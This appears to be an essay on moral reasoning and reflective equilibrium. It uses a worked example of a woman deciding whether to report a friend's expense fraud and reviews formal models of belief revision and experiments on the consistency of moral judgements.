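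Ruth could apply the test to whatever keeps her quiet. If it is fear of awkward lunches, she would probably be happy to lose the fear, which suggests that her conduct is at fault. If it is loyalty to a friend, she might refuse the pill. In that case, she may value loyalty, and her standard of reporting anyone may have left it out.

Commenters raised several objections:

- The test may be close to a tautology. Of course people want what they think is good to go on seeming good to them, but that doesn't explain what makes it good.
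- People change their minds. Someone who decides that eating meat is fine might take a pill to remove her revulsion at slaughter. If she later decides that it is wrong, she will have lost the reaction that could have warned her.
- The two pills do different things. The allergy pill changes the sufferer's body and leaves her values alone, whereas Gandhi's pill changes what he wants.
- The cost of refusing can be enormous. One commenter thought that Gandhi would probably refuse even if somebody were going to kill twenty people unless he took the pill, since he would then spend the rest of his life working against what he now values. Another thought the test breaks down in extreme cases like this.
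- People may refuse for reasons unrelated to morality. A person might not dare to alter some harmless quirk in case it upset the rest of her mind.

The tautology objection is right if the test is supposed to define morality, but Ruth only needs to find out what she thinks. The worry about harmless quirks is more serious for her, because she might refuse to give up loyalty just out of caution. Her answer is most informative when it is inconvenient for her. If she would take a pill that made her report people more often, even though it would leave her worse off, she probably thinks she ought to report them.

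### Which intuitions to trust

To revise her view about reporting, Ruth has to rely on other intuitions, and some may deserve more trust than others. Huemer (2008), in *Revisionary Intuitionism*, believes that there are objective moral truths and that people know them through intuition. He also takes seriously four reasons for doubting intuitions:

- They conflict, sometimes because of factors that seem irrelevant. Most people think it is seriously wrong to let a child drown in a shallow pond to keep one's clothes clean, but not to keep money that could relieve a famine. One suggested explanation is that the drowning child's suffering is more conspicuous.
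- They vary between cultures. Many societies have accepted slavery or infanticide.
- Evolution may have favoured some of them whether or not they are true, such as the belief that people owe far more to their own children than to anyone else's.
- Self-interest and strong emotions can distort them.

The philosopher Sharon Street argues that if most of our moral judgements are mistaken, reflection can't help, since it only tests some of these judgements against others. Huemer answers with the example of a detective who interviews six witnesses separately about a getaway car. Four report different number plates, and the other two report the same one. Most of the witnesses are wrong, but the detective can be confident in the shared number, because the chance of two witnesses giving the same wrong number at random is about one in 145 million.

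The example works because the witnesses have not talked to each other. People raised in one culture are more like witnesses who have, so their agreement proves less. Huemer therefore advises people to look for a large body of intuitions that fit together, to avoid those that are peculiar to one culture or flatter it, and to distrust those that favour themselves or behaviour likely to spread their genes. The rule about self-favouring intuitions counts against Ruth if she decides, with Jane's receipt in her hand, that she has no duty to report. It may also count against some of her more generous statements, if she made them partly because they made her look good.

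Huemer also compares intuitions by how general they are. Intuitions about particular cases are the most exposed to emotion and upbringing. Very general ones are less exposed, but people tend to accept them after thinking only of typical examples. For instance, if two assassins shoot at the same man, the first bullet to arrive kills him, though the other would have killed him anyway. This is a counterexample to the obvious-sounding claim that an effect would not have happened without its cause.

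Moderately general principles, such as "adultery is wrong", can go wrong in both ways. Ruth's standards about promises and misconduct are of this kind, as are the rules Hare wanted people to live by. The two philosophers need not disagree, since a rule can be useful in daily life and still be poor evidence about what is right.

Huemer most trusts what he calls formal intuitions. These limit how moral judgements can fit together, without implying that anything in particular is good or bad. One is that if it is wrong to do A and wrong to do B, it is wrong to do both. He uses it against the common view that some ways of harming a person are wrong even when they bring someone else a slightly greater benefit. Suppose two acts affect two people as follows.

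| Act | Effect on the first person | Effect on the second person |
|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | +2 |
| B | +2 | −1 |
| Both | +1 | +1 |

If each act harms someone in a forbidden way, each is wrong. By the formal principle, doing both is wrong too, even though both people end up better off. Huemer thinks this may be a reason to give up the common view.

Even the intuitions Huemer trusts most need checking against cases. One is the principle that if A is wrong and B is wrong, it is wrong to do both. As it stands, this seems false. It is wrong to anaesthetise a healthy stranger and wrong to operate on a patient without an anaesthetic, but a surgeon who anaesthetises and operates on a patient who needs surgery may be acting well. Huemer also gives a more careful version, on which it is wrong to do both if A is wrong and B is wrong given that one does A. A defender of the common view can reply that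 B stops being wrong once A has benefited the person B harms. Huemer mentions this reply but leaves it for another occasion.

His method assumes there is a moral truth that biases lead people away from. Carlsmith warns that someone who rejects moral truth can't dismiss a reaction merely because culture or evolution produced it, since culture and evolution produced all her other reactions too. Like the pork eater, she can still ask whether she wants to follow a reaction now that she knows where it came from.

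### Planning around one's own failings

If Ruth decides that her conduct is at fault, she may not be able to change it quickly. In *Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning*, Stephen White asks whether someone in this position can plan on the assumption that she will go on behaving badly, using the example of a Mother's Day call that will probably turn cruel. A simple answer is to choose whatever has the highest expected value. Suppose a kind call is worth 10, a polite email 4 and a cruel call −20. If p is the chance of staying kind, calling is worth 10p − 20(1 − p). This exceeds 4 only if p is above 0.8, so on this answer anyone less sure of staying kind should send the email.

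Berislav Marušić objects to this kind of reasoning. He argues that whether I am cruel to my mother is up to me, so I should decide to be kind and not consult the evidence about whether I will be. In his view, if I predict my own cruelty, I treat it as something outside my control. White replies that a person can accept full responsibility for what she would say on the telephone and still doubt that she would keep a resolution made beforehand. White seems right, and a caller who ignored how she had behaved in the past would risk hurting her mother.

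White agrees that some predictions are just excuses. For example, Pierre's friend has told him an embarrassing secret. Pierre is bad at keeping secrets and will almost certainly let it out one day, so he reasons that he may as well tell it now, while it will get a laugh. Telling it now seems to have the higher expected value, because betraying a friend for a laugh is better than betraying him for nothing.

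To rule this out, White proposes that a reason for the second-best option should count only if it isn't also a reason to prefer that option to the best one. Sparing a mother's feelings counts, because it is a reason to send an email instead of making a cruel call, but not instead of making a kind one. Getting a laugh doesn't count, because it is a reason for Pierre to tell the secret now rather than keep it for ever.

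Schwenkler and Bierson, in *Rules, Rights, and Hedges*, think White's rule excludes too much. In one of their cases, a billionaire will give a fortune to charity if you train for a marathon and finish it. You doubt that you would keep up the training, and registering would mean missing your child's piano recital. Suppose that the best option is to register, train and finish. The recital is a reason to decline rather than do even that, so under White's rule it can't count at all, which they find incredible. They also object that Marušić applies different standards to oneself and to others. Anyone hiring a firefighter would consider whether a candidate might lose his nerve, so a cowardly person should consider the same thing before taking the job.

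Their own account draws on the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, who distinguished outcomes that people have reason to seek or avoid from rules that exclude options. A chess player who has already moved her king can't castle, however many pieces it would save. Promises also exclude options. Someone afraid of flying may turn down a wedding invitation because she expects to back out at the airport. But once she has promised to come, she can't accept a more convenient invitation for the same day on the grounds that she would probably have backed out anyway. There are exceptions when enough is at stake. A gambling addict may break a promise to attend a party if it turns out to be in a casino, where he might lose his family's savings.

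Schwenkler and Bierson seem to handle these cases better than White does, but they need some way to say how much has to be at stake before breaking a promise is justified. Ruth, who breaks three small promises in ten, can put their account to use. If a neighbour asks her to help him move house on Saturday, she may say no because she might not turn up, which gives him time to find someone more reliable. If she has already said yes, her poor record is no reason to accept a better offer on Friday. Schwenkler and Bierson would also let her count the pleasure of a free Saturday as a reason to say no when he first asks, but White would not, because that pleasure is also a reason to prefer saying no over promising and then helping.

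Planning for failure can also make failure more likely. White describes Patty, who is giving up smoking but keeps a nearly full packet of cigarettes because she will probably relapse and would then save $10. His rule about reasons doesn't forbid this, because saving money is compatible with giving up for good. But the packet will be in the house when she next craves a cigarette. He suspects that in such cases limiting the harm from failure should matter less than having the best chance of success. Ruth would make the same mistake if she prepared a good excuse for keeping quiet about Jane in case she lost her nerve.

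## Searching for a coherent set of moral views

Suppose Ruth decides that her conduct was fine and her standard was wrong. She used to say that one ought to report anyone who cheats the firm, and she now thinks friendship is a good enough reason to keep quiet. This resolves the conflict she had noticed but creates another, because she also thinks a nurse should report a friend who steals morphine. She reasonably limits the excuse to cases involving money, but that conflicts with the anger she remembers feeling when a charity's treasurer covered for a friend who was taking donations.

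Ruth could continue like this until she stops noticing conflicts, but reflective equilibrium requires a more thorough search. Philosophers have mostly described that search in metaphors such as "going back and forth". A few have now written it as a computer program, which requires them to specify each step exactly.

### A model of the search

*Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* (Beisbart, Betz and Brun, 2021) represents a topic as a fixed list of sentences and the logical relations between them. A simulated person can accept a sentence, reject it or have no view. Her commitments are the sentences she accepts or rejects, and her theory is a set of principles from the same list. Knight draws a similar distinction in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy between judgements, which are the views a person actually holds, and principles, which are attempts to represent her outlook.

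The theory has to be consistent. The commitments don't, except that she can't accept a sentence and also its denial. She starts with some commitments and then follows three rules:

1. Keep the commitments fixed and choose the theory that gives the highest score.
2. Keep the theory fixed and choose the commitments that give the highest score.
3. Repeat until neither step changes anything.

The process always stops, because every change raises the score and there are only so many combinations to try.

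The score has three parts. Account measures how well the theory fits the current commitments. Systematicity rewards a theory that gets many consequences out of few principles. Faithfulness measures how many of her original commitments she has kept. With the weights that Beisbart and colleagues used in their examples, the total is:

**Z = 0.35·A + 0.55·S + 0.10·F**

where

- A = 1 − (a/n)²
- S = 1 − ((p − 1)/c)²
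- F = 1 − (f/n)²

Here n is the number of sentences on the list, counting a sentence and its denial as one. The value of a is the sum of 1 for each commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to imply and 0.3 for each consequence of the theory on which she has no view. The theory has p principles and c consequences, including the principles themselves. She has dropped or reversed f of her original commitments.

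### Ruth's views, worked by hand

Ruth is considering four sentences. The first is a general principle, that one ought to report anyone who cheats the firm. The other three follow from it and say that one ought to report a stranger who cheats the firm, a friend who does, and a disliked colleague who does. At first, Ruth thinks she ought to report the stranger and the colleague but not the friend, and she has no view on the principle.

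She first looks for a theory. Her commitments haven't changed yet, so faithfulness is 1 whichever theory she picks.

| Theory | Account | Systematicity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report anyone | 0.894 | 1 | 0.963 |
| Report strangers | 0.750 | 1 | 0.913 |
| Her three verdicts, listed as three principles | 0.994 | 0.750 | 0.861 |

The list of verdicts fits her views almost perfectly, but it is barely a theory. "Report anyone" is a better candidate than the list or any of the others, although it gives the wrong verdict about the friend.

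Now she keeps that theory and reconsiders her commitments. In each row below she also accepts the principle itself.

| View about the friend | Account | Faithfulness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still don't report | 0.938 | 1 | 0.978 |
| No view | 0.994 | 0.938 | 0.992 |
| Report | 1 | 0.938 | 0.994 |

So Ruth changes her mind and concludes that she ought to report friends too. No further step would raise the score, so the process stops.

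This result depends on the weights. If account had a weight of 0.10 and faithfulness 0.35, the top and bottom scores in the last table would change places. Ruth would accept "report anyone" and still think that she shouldn't report a friend. She would start with consistent views and end with contradictory ones, and under the model's rules she would have no reason to revise them.

It depends even more on which sentences are on the list. If we add a fifth, "report anyone except friends", it implies all three of her original verdicts, so she can adopt it as her only principle, keep all three verdicts, and get a perfect score of 1.

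Kagan would call that exception a dangling distinction unless something deeper explained it, but the formula counts "report anyone except friends" as one principle, as simple as "report anyone". Beisbart and colleagues know that counting principles is a crude measure of simplicity and suggest leaving complicated principles off the list. Somebody then has to decide whether an exception for friends is too complicated to include, which is very close to the moral question Ruth was trying to answer. So I would give little weight to her first search ending with reporting friends.

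### How often the search succeeds

Beisbart and colleagues tried their rules on seven sentences, two of which were rival principles. In one run the simulated person had five commitments. Two followed only from the first principle, two only from the second, and one from both. She picked one of the principles at random and adopted it, plus one commitment it didn't imply as an extra rule. In the next round she dropped the extra rule, because a theory with one principle scores higher, and then dropped the commitment too.

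From 500 random starting points on the same seven sentences, 95% of runs reached the best available score. When the researchers varied the weights instead, 88% did. The other runs stopped at a lower score because each step changes only the person's theory or only their commitments. Reaching a better combination may require changing both at once, when neither change alone is an improvement.

Those conditions were favorable. In *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, Freivogel and Cacean (2024) ran the model on 200 random topics of six to nine sentences, with 36 different sets of weights. They also tested three variations of the model. One didn't square the penalties in the score, since nobody had given a reason for squaring them. The other two let a person change her view of only one sentence at each step, because real people don't compare every possible theory before adopting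 one.

The table gives the share of end points that had the best possible score, the share that were full equilibria, and how often inconsistent starting positions led to consistent commitments. A full equilibrium has the best possible score, and its theory implies all of the person's commitments and nothing else.

| Version | Best score | Full equilibrium | Inconsistency removed |
|---|---|---|---|
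| Original | 76% | 9% | 46% |
| Original, one sentence at a time | 33% | 5% | 45% |
| Without squares | 73% | 24% | 42% |
| Without squares, one sentence at a time | 45% | 20% | 64% |

Changing one sentence at a time is the most realistic way to search, but on average it finds the best score less often. Freivogel and Cacean also found that its success rate falls as the list gets longer, so it may work poorly for anyone with more than nine moral beliefs. An exception is the last version in the table, which reaches the best score more often than any of the others when systematicity weighs more than account.

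The figures for consistency are lower than one might expect from a method meant to produce coherence, but they are averages over very different weights. Freivogel and Cacean found that in the versions without squares, the search always removes an inconsistency if account has more weight than faithfulness, and never does if account has less. Ruth's contradiction had the same cause. The search rarely turns consistent views into inconsistent ones; this happened in about 4% of the original model's end points.

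Full equilibrium is rare for a different reason. A state can get the best possible score even if the theory fits the person's views only loosely, as long as the theory is simple enough or she is attached to her old views. Under the original scoring, Freivogel and Cacean count only 11.5% of the best-scoring states as full equilibria.

Freivogel and Cacean decline to draw a general conclusion about how well the models perform, because performance depends heavily on the weights and the topic. Their caution seems right. Random topics may be harder or easier than moral ones, and nobody knows what weights people use.

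### The cost of searching

The simulations stop at nine sentences because the number of possibilities grows exponentially. With three possible attitudes to each sentence, nine sentences allow 3⁹, or 19,683, sets of commitments, and a hundred allow about 5 × 10⁴⁷. Someone with a hundred sentences who changes one view at a time has only 200 alternatives to consider at each step, so a person might search that way even though it works less well.

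Even checking beliefs for contradictions can take too long to be practical. In *Minimal Rationality* (1986), the philosopher Christopher Cherniak considered testing 138 independent beliefs with a truth table, which has a row for every combination of true and false. The table would need 2¹³⁸ rows, about 3.5 × 10⁴¹. A computer that checked each row in the time light takes to cross a proton would still need around 60 billion years, more than four times the age of the universe.

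A truth table is the most laborious way to check for contradictions, though. Programs that look for them skip most of the rows and often handle thousands of sentences. Cherniak's figure therefore rules out only the truth-table method. Showing that the problem itself is hard requires a different kind of argument, and one exists for coherence.

*Coherence as Constraint Satisfaction* (Thagard and Verbeurgt, 1998) describes coherence as a problem of sorting a set of elements, such as beliefs, into those a person accepts and those she rejects. Some pairs of elements belong together, and she satisfies that constraint by accepting both or rejecting both. Other pairs conflict, and she satisfies that constraint by accepting one and rejecting the other. Every constraint has a weight, and the most coherent division satisfies constraints with the largest total weight.

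Finding a person's most coherent set of beliefs is NP-hard, which means it is at least as hard as every problem in a large class whose solutions are easy to check once found. Computer scientists widely believe that no method can solve every case of such a problem in a time that grows only moderately with its size. So people almost certainly have no quick procedure that always finds their most coherent set.

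Hardness in this sense implies much less than it may seem to, because it concerns only finding the very best division in the worst cases as they get larger. Small cases can be easy, and so can large ones with a convenient structure. Thagard and Verbeurgt offer several approximation methods, including one that uses a neural network. For problems of this type, a technique that Michel Goemans and David Williamson published in the 1990s guarantees an average of at least 87.8% of the best possible total.

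*The Incoherence of Heuristically Explaining Coherence* rejects approximation only as an explanation of how the mind works. It argues that psychologists who claim the mind maximises coherence have to explain how it could do so, and that a shortcut that usually falls short of the maximum doesn't explain this. Ruth is trying to improve her views, not explain how minds work, so a shortcut is fine for her if it leads to better views.

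Whether it does is less clear. The philosopher Elijah Millgram argued in *Coherence: The Price of the Ticket* (2000) that a set of beliefs can be nearly as coherent as the most coherent set and have very little in common with it. Ruth's four sentences illustrate this. Her best score was 0.994. If she had adopted "don't report friends" as her only principle, rejected "report anyone", and given up her views on strangers and disliked colleagues, she would have scored 0.975. That is 98% of her best score, but with the opposite verdict on the only case she was worried about.

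Millgram (2014), in *Some Uses of Reflective Equilibrium*, adds that settling for the second-best or tenth-best theory matters more in some fields than in others. A slightly clumsy grammar of English is still useful, but it is harder to accept a slightly less coherent moral theory if it implies that Ruth should do the opposite of what the most coherent one requires.

### Working on small clusters

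People can make the search manageable by dividing it up. If Ruth sorted 138 beliefs into 23 clusters of six, she would need a truth table of only 64 rows for each cluster, or 1,472 rows altogether. A computer could then check every pair of clusters almost instantly, using about a million rows in total.

But checking clusters two at a time would miss conflicts that involve three. Ruth might believe that she ought to treat all her colleagues alike, that she ought to report colleagues who are strangers to her, and that she ought not to report colleagues who are friends. The three beliefs are inconsistent together, though any two are compatible. If each belief were in a different cluster, she could check every pair of clusters without finding the conflict.

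Millgram tells a story about a mad scientist who wants a supercomputer to do his research. He loads it with the best textbooks and a library of observations and tells it to remove the inconsistencies first. This turns out to be impossible, so he scraps the supercomputer and sends out a fleet of robots, each with its own memory. Millgram uses the story to suggest why we call it irrational for one person to believe both a claim and its denial, but call it mere disagreement when two people believe one each. Removing inconsistencies is a smaller task when it covers only one person's beliefs.

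The job is still too big for one person, so Ruth has to narrow it further. It would make sense for her to start with the views that bear on the decisions at the top of her list. She can check her views on promises against her views on lying, forgiveness and her own excuses, and leave her opinions about trolleys for later. She may miss a conflict she hasn't looked for, but that risk is tolerable if she rechecks the relevant clusters of views whenever a case draws on two or three of them, as a friend's fraud does.

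### Which belief to drop

When Ruth finds a conflict between her beliefs, she needs a way to choose which to give up. Goodman made the choice depend on what a person is unwilling to amend. The usual way to make this more definite is to have her drop the belief she is least sure of.

Resolving conflicts between moral beliefs one at a time can go badly. Suppose someone is 80% sure that loyalty to her friends comes before everything else at work. She is also 70% sure of each of three beliefs that conflict with this one: that she should report friends who steal, mark their work honestly, and not hire them over better candidates. If she drops the belief she is less sure of in each conflict, she keeps the one about loyalty and loses the other three. If she considered all the conflicts together, she could see that giving up the belief about loyalty would let her keep the rest.

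She might then add up her confidence in the beliefs on each side and drop the side with the lower total, which here is loyalty, at 80 against 210. This is better, but the result depends on how she counts beliefs. If "I should mark friends' work honestly" and "I shouldn't hire them over better candidates" are really one belief about favouritism, the total on that side falls to 140. If she splits loyalty into loyalty to Tom, to Jane and to Priya, its total rises to 240 and she would keep it.

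The three beliefs about friends may also rest on the same reason, and if so, her confidence in one adds little support for the others. Knight's case of nine weak judgements against one strong one has the same problem, because the nine should outweigh the one only if they are more or less independent.

Beisbart and colleagues leave differences in confidence out of their model for simplicity, and say that adding them would be easy. The arithmetic would be easy, but a programmer would find it as hard as Ruth does to decide what counts as one belief. In practice, Ruth could use the totals to notice when one belief causes many conflicts, and then ask what reasons she has for it.

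### More than one place to stop

The simulated person with two rival principles could have ended up with either one. Although she had a single starting point and followed the rules correctly, a random choice in the first step determined which principle she would believe at the end.

Further simulations with the same model used 13,000 random topics. Of the starting points that led to at least one full equilibrium, about three-quarters led to exactly one, and the rest could lead to several. But when two people had different starting points on the same topic and each could reach only one full equilibrium, it was the same one in only about 27% of pairs.

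Their views did move closer together. At the start, 7% of the pairs had compatible commitments, compared with 31% at the end. Simple theories seem to be responsible, since people who insist on few principles have fewer positions to choose from. On a typical topic, about 870 different starting points led to 22 end points. But the end points still varied widely, since every sentence on the list was accepted in at least one of them and rejected in at least one other.

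Baumgaertner and Lassiter's *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* (2023) uses a different model, in which simulated people come across cases one at a time, as philosophers do with thought experiments. Each person's rule consists of a central case and a tolerance for how far other cases may differ from it. When a person's intuition about a new case conflicts with the rule, she can ignore the intuition, postpone the case, or change either the central case or the tolerance.

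Ten people who start with different rules end up with nearly ten different equilibria. Ten who start with the same rule still tend to drift apart, and they drift further the more intuitions they have, because every conflict is another chance to respond differently. Baumgaertner and Lassiter could get all ten to agree only when the ten began with the same rule, met the cases in the same order, resolved conflicts in similar ways and agreed on which features of a case matter most, and even then the ten sometimes diverged.

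The problem is probably somewhat less severe in reality than in the model. People in the model never reconsider a case after judging it, so the cases they meet first have a permanent influence. They also never talk to each other, and Baumgaertner and Lassiter suspect that conversation explains much of the agreement in real communities.

Still, the order of cases could easily matter to Ruth. If she thinks first about a stranger who steals thousands, she may conclude that she should report anyone, and treat her reluctance to report friends as weakness. If she begins with Jane's £12, she may conclude that she should let people put things right quietly, and see the stranger as an exception.

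Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath, in *Is Reflective Equilibrium Enough?* (2010), point out that one might expect a good method of inquiry to lead rational people to the same views if they follow it perfectly. On that view, a method that leads them to different end points is defective. A defender of reflective equilibrium can reply that ethics may have more than one acceptable answer, or that the evidence may not settle which answer is right. Both replies are reasonable, but they make it harder for Ruth to treat her own end point as the truth about whom to report.

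### Stopping because nothing bothers you

If Ruth can see only the next step, she may feel no urge to revise her views even when a better set is several steps away. In the simulations, a person stops when no available step looks like an improvement. About a quarter of the original model's end points fell short of the best score, and two-thirds did when only one change could be made at a time.

Real people also feel settled because they get tired or bored, or avoid the subject. In Plato's dialogue, Euthyphro stops defending his account of piety because he remembers that he is late for an appointment. He has resolved nothing, but stopping there may feel natural to him.

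A set of views can also be stable without being coherent. Millgram compares such a set to the platform of a political party. The party adds one clause to stop a faction from leaving and another to keep a rival faction. When nobody is threatening to leave, the platform is in equilibrium, but no one would expect it to make sense as a whole. Ruth's views could be like this if she has a rule that satisfies her conscience and an exception that satisfies her friends, and she doesn't want to think about either.

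He also describes couples who take on each other's tastes and opinions and go back to their old ones after they break up. They had adjusted to each other without being persuaded. Ruth could use this as a test. If her view that nobody should report a friend fades when she changes jobs and stops having lunch with Jane, it was probably an accommodation.

Millgram draws a bolder conclusion, that people should treat equilibrium as a signal to challenge their views. When Ruth's views all fit together and nothing bothers her, she should try out the opinions of someone who disagrees with her, perhaps even adopting them for a while. This is good advice for someone who is stuck, but less good for someone who has only forty hours a year for self-improvement and will sometimes have to act on views she hasn't challenged lately.

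### Coherent and wrong

Even the best possible coherence score may do little to support a set of views. In Thagard and Verbeurgt's sorting problem, suppose "friends come first" belongs together with "keep quiet about a friend's fraud", and both conflict with "report anyone". Ruth satisfies every constraint if she accepts the first two and rejects the third, but also if she does the reverse. In general, swapping everything a person accepts with everything she rejects leaves the score unchanged, so coherence alone can never favour a set of views over its exact opposite. Choosing between them requires giving some beliefs priority, which Thagard and Verbeurgt allow.

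For moral beliefs, the head start usually comes from the person's considered judgements, which can be terrible. Kelly and McGrath imagine someone who calmly and confidently believes that people are sometimes morally required to kill at random. He might follow the method without a mistake and still hold this belief at the end. It doesn't seem reasonable for him to hold it, however well it fits with his other views. If only reasonable judgements were allowed at the beginning, the reasonableness of the final views would depend mostly on whatever made those judgements reasonable, which the method doesn't explain.

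Allan Gibbard's "ideally coherent Caligula" raises the same worry about values. This Caligula wants above all to make other people suffer. He knows all the facts, has thought his aims through, and is fully consistent. Greater consistency would only make someone with his main aim more dangerous.

Knight admits that the wide method is fallible but insists on it, so that the would-be random killer can't simply make his existing views consistent. Kauppinen and Hirvelä's Oona, for instance, revised her principle because of an argument from outside her starting convictions. Ordinary people with ugly moral views often hold other views that conflict with these, such as a belief that their own suffering matters, and a wide search may lead them to revise the ugly ones.

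This is a good reply for most people. It doesn't work for Caligula because, as described, none of his other views counts against his cruelty. Knight's fallibilism accounts for him only in the sense that the method was never guaranteed to work for everybody. I doubt that any method would if it had to start from what someone like Caligula already accepts. The objection is therefore stronger against the claim that equilibrium is enough to justify a belief than against the advice to seek it.

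Millgram goes further and doubts that philosophers should use the method at all without a special reason for the subject at hand. Grammarians have such a reason, because a language is a tool for communication and its rules can't be too far from what its speakers find correct. Rawls had one too, because political institutions collapse if the people who live under them find them unreasonable. Physicists don't, because whether a theory feels right has no bearing on whether it is true. Morality could resemble either kind of subject. If it is partly a set of rules for living together, as the defender of the eleventh man thought, people do have to find its demands acceptable. If moral truths hold whatever anyone thinks, the fact that we find a moral view acceptable is weaker evidence that it is true.

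Some people hope to avoid all this by appealing to a better version of themselves. On this view, Ruth ought to do whatever she would want to do if she knew everything relevant and had as long as she liked to reflect. In *On the Limits of Idealized Values* (2021), Carlsmith finds this less helpful than it sounds, because there are many ways to idealise a person. One version of Ruth reads all of moral philosophy, another spends ten years as a nurse, and a third edits her own emotions. They may give different advice, and Ruth has only her present values to decide which of them to follow. If she chooses the version whose advice she likes best, she is relying on the values she already had, and consulting the others was unnecessary.

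She can get something more modest from the idea and the simulations. She could work through the same cases twice, a few months apart, starting once with the strangers and once with the friends, and ask someone with different politics to do the same. Agreement between people from the same culture would not prove much, but a view that changes with the order of the cases is unreliable. If every attempt leads to the conclusion that she should report a stranger who steals thousands, but the attempts differ on Jane's £12, she can start preparing for the first case without settling the second.

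## Whether reflection makes moral judgements more consistent

The simulated people never overlooked a conflict, because a program tracked conflicts for them. Ruth has to notice that her anger at the charity's treasurer clashes with her silence about Jane, care about the clash, and still hold her revised view a month later. Experiments suggest that people often judge two similar cases more alike when they see them side by side. There is much less evidence that they do so for good reasons or that the change lasts.

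### Seeing similar cases together

In 2012 the philosophers Richmond Campbell and Victor Kumar described an everyday process they called moral consistency reasoning. A person notices that she has judged two cases differently and looks for a difference that would justify this. If she can't find one, she feels pressure to change one of her judgements. For example, if Ruth blames a treasurer for stealing from a charity but excuses herself for padding her expenses, she could decide that stealing from a charity is worse, forgive the treasurer, or blame herself. She can resolve this particular inconsistency by comparing the two cases, without a general principle.

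Veronika Luptakova, Alex Voorhoeve and Matteo Galizzi measured how often people make such repairs in *Fallible but improvable*, a 2026 conference paper. In their main experiment, 1,313 people rated five pairs of cases online on a six-point scale. The researchers considered the cases in each pair morally equivalent, but people rated them differently 62% of the time.

Everyone then judged the cases again. One group saw them separately, as before, and another saw each pair on one screen. A third group also saw the pairs together, but first reviewed their earlier answers and said whether these were consistent. The table covers the pairs that people had rated differently in the first round.

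| Second round | Cases shown separately | Cases shown together | Together, after a consistency check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference grew | 7% | 7% | 5% |
| No change | 37% | 25% | 29% |
| Difference shrank but remained | 18% | 16% | 15% |
| Difference disappeared | 38% | 52% | 51% |

Some of these differences would have shrunk even if nobody had thought about them. If a person's ratings vary at random, a pair she rated far apart the first time will probably come out closer the second time. But random variation would also push apart some pairs that she had first rated alike. The researchers' overall score avoids this problem because it adds up the differences across all five pairs. It ranges from 0, when the ratings within every pair are identical, to 25.

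The inconsistency score fell from 5.1 to 3.7 for people who saw the cases separately, from 5.1 to 3.0 for those who saw them together, and from 5.3 to 2.8 for those who saw them together and also checked their consistency. The advantage of seeing cases together was statistically significant, but the further benefit of the check was not. So Kahneman seems to have been right that comparison helps people to be consistent, though even the group that did best kept more than half of its original inconsistency.

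People who recognised that they had been inconsistent were more likely to change their answers, though some did not. Others became more consistent without ever admitting to an inconsistency.

A low inconsistency score does not always indicate better moral judgement. A bored participant who rated every case a 3 would look perfectly consistent. Someone who saw a real moral difference between two cases would look inconsistent if the researchers had missed that difference.

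Ruth might find more of her conflicts if she swapped lists with a friend and they checked each other's. *Do people better recognize inconsistencies in others’ moral judgments than their own?* (Luptakova, Galizzi and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 814 and 1,623 people, representative of the UK population. In both, people were more likely to recognise inconsistency in other people's moral judgements than in their own.

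Two people may resolve the same conflict between their intuitions in opposite ways. Barak-Corren and colleagues (2016) used two problems in which someone can save several people by harming one, intentionally in one problem and as a side effect in the other. People who judge the problems separately tend to accept the harm only when it is a side effect. When participants considered both together, they gave up this distinction, but some then favoured acting in both cases and others in neither. Each participant became more consistent, while the group potentially became more divided.

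### One awkward case

Reflective equilibrium also requires people to test their principles against cases. Horne, Powell and Hummel (2015), in *A Single Counterexample Leads to Moral Belief Revision*, examined how one conflicting case affects belief in a widely held principle. Most people strongly accept that people in life-or-death situations should always take whatever means necessary to save the most lives. Yet nearly everyone also thinks it would be wrong to kill one person and use the organs to save five patients.

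In the first experiment, 195 people judged six short stories online. Some read the transplant case last, and the others never saw it. Everyone then used an unnumbered slider to mark how far they agreed with the principle. The researchers mixed in unrelated stories and statements to hide what they were testing.

About six hours later, 67 people marked their agreement again without rereading the transplant case. Among them, those who had read the case agreed with the principle less than those who hadn't, by about 0.8 standard deviations in the morning and still about 0.6 in the evening.

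People might have remembered roughly where they had put the slider, so in a second experiment, which 117 people completed, some participants rated the principle only after the delay. If we picked one of them who had read the transplant case and one who hadn't, the one who had read it would have the lower rating about 67% of the time, compared with 50% if the case had no effect. Among people who had also rated the principle earlier in the day, the figure was about 80%. But among those who had read the transplant case, the evening ratings did not differ significantly between people who had rated the principle earlier and people who hadn't.

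This is good evidence that people revise a principle without being asked, and that the revision can outlast a passing emotion. But six hours is a short time, and about two-thirds of the participants dropped out, although their first ratings did not differ significantly from those of the people who stayed. The researchers also never asked anyone about the principle before the transplant case, so they could compare groups but not observe individuals changing their minds.

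It is also unclear how much consistency people gained. Because the principle contains the word "always", a single exception refutes it. Someone who moves the slider from 80 to 60 after rejecting the transplant still leans towards accepting a principle that contradicts her verdict. Horne and colleagues add that some people may not have been thinking of killing when they read "whatever means necessary". For them, the transplant case may have clarified the principle without exposing any conflict.

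### Philosophers and the order of cases

Moral philosophers have had a lot of practice at making moral judgements, which might make them more consistent. Some philosophers have therefore argued that experiments on ordinary people show little about trained experts. *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a Daily Nous guest post about attempts to test this "expertise defence", suggests that the defence may only have postponed the challenge that those experiments pose to philosophers.

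In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) found that the order in which philosophers read moral cases affected their verdicts about as much as it affected other people's. For their follow-up, *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, they recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. They chose versions of the trolley problem because most philosophers would recognise them.

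In the switch case, someone diverts a runaway boxcar from five people towards one. Participants read this case and one other, in which someone stops the boxcar either by pushing a hiker in front of it or by dropping a person through a trapdoor. They rated each act from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad).

| Pair of cases | Rated alike when the switch came first | Rated alike when the switch came second |
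|---|---|---|
| Switch and push | 24% | 45% |
| Switch and trapdoor | 46% | 70% |

At least a fifth of these people would have answered differently about whether the two cases were alike if they had read them in the other order. Philosophers were no less affected than other academics, even if they claimed expertise on these problems or said they already had a stable opinion. Among 99 ethics specialists, 26% of those who read the cases in one order rated them alike, compared with 56% of those who read them in the other, though the sample was too small to show that specialists did worse than their colleagues.

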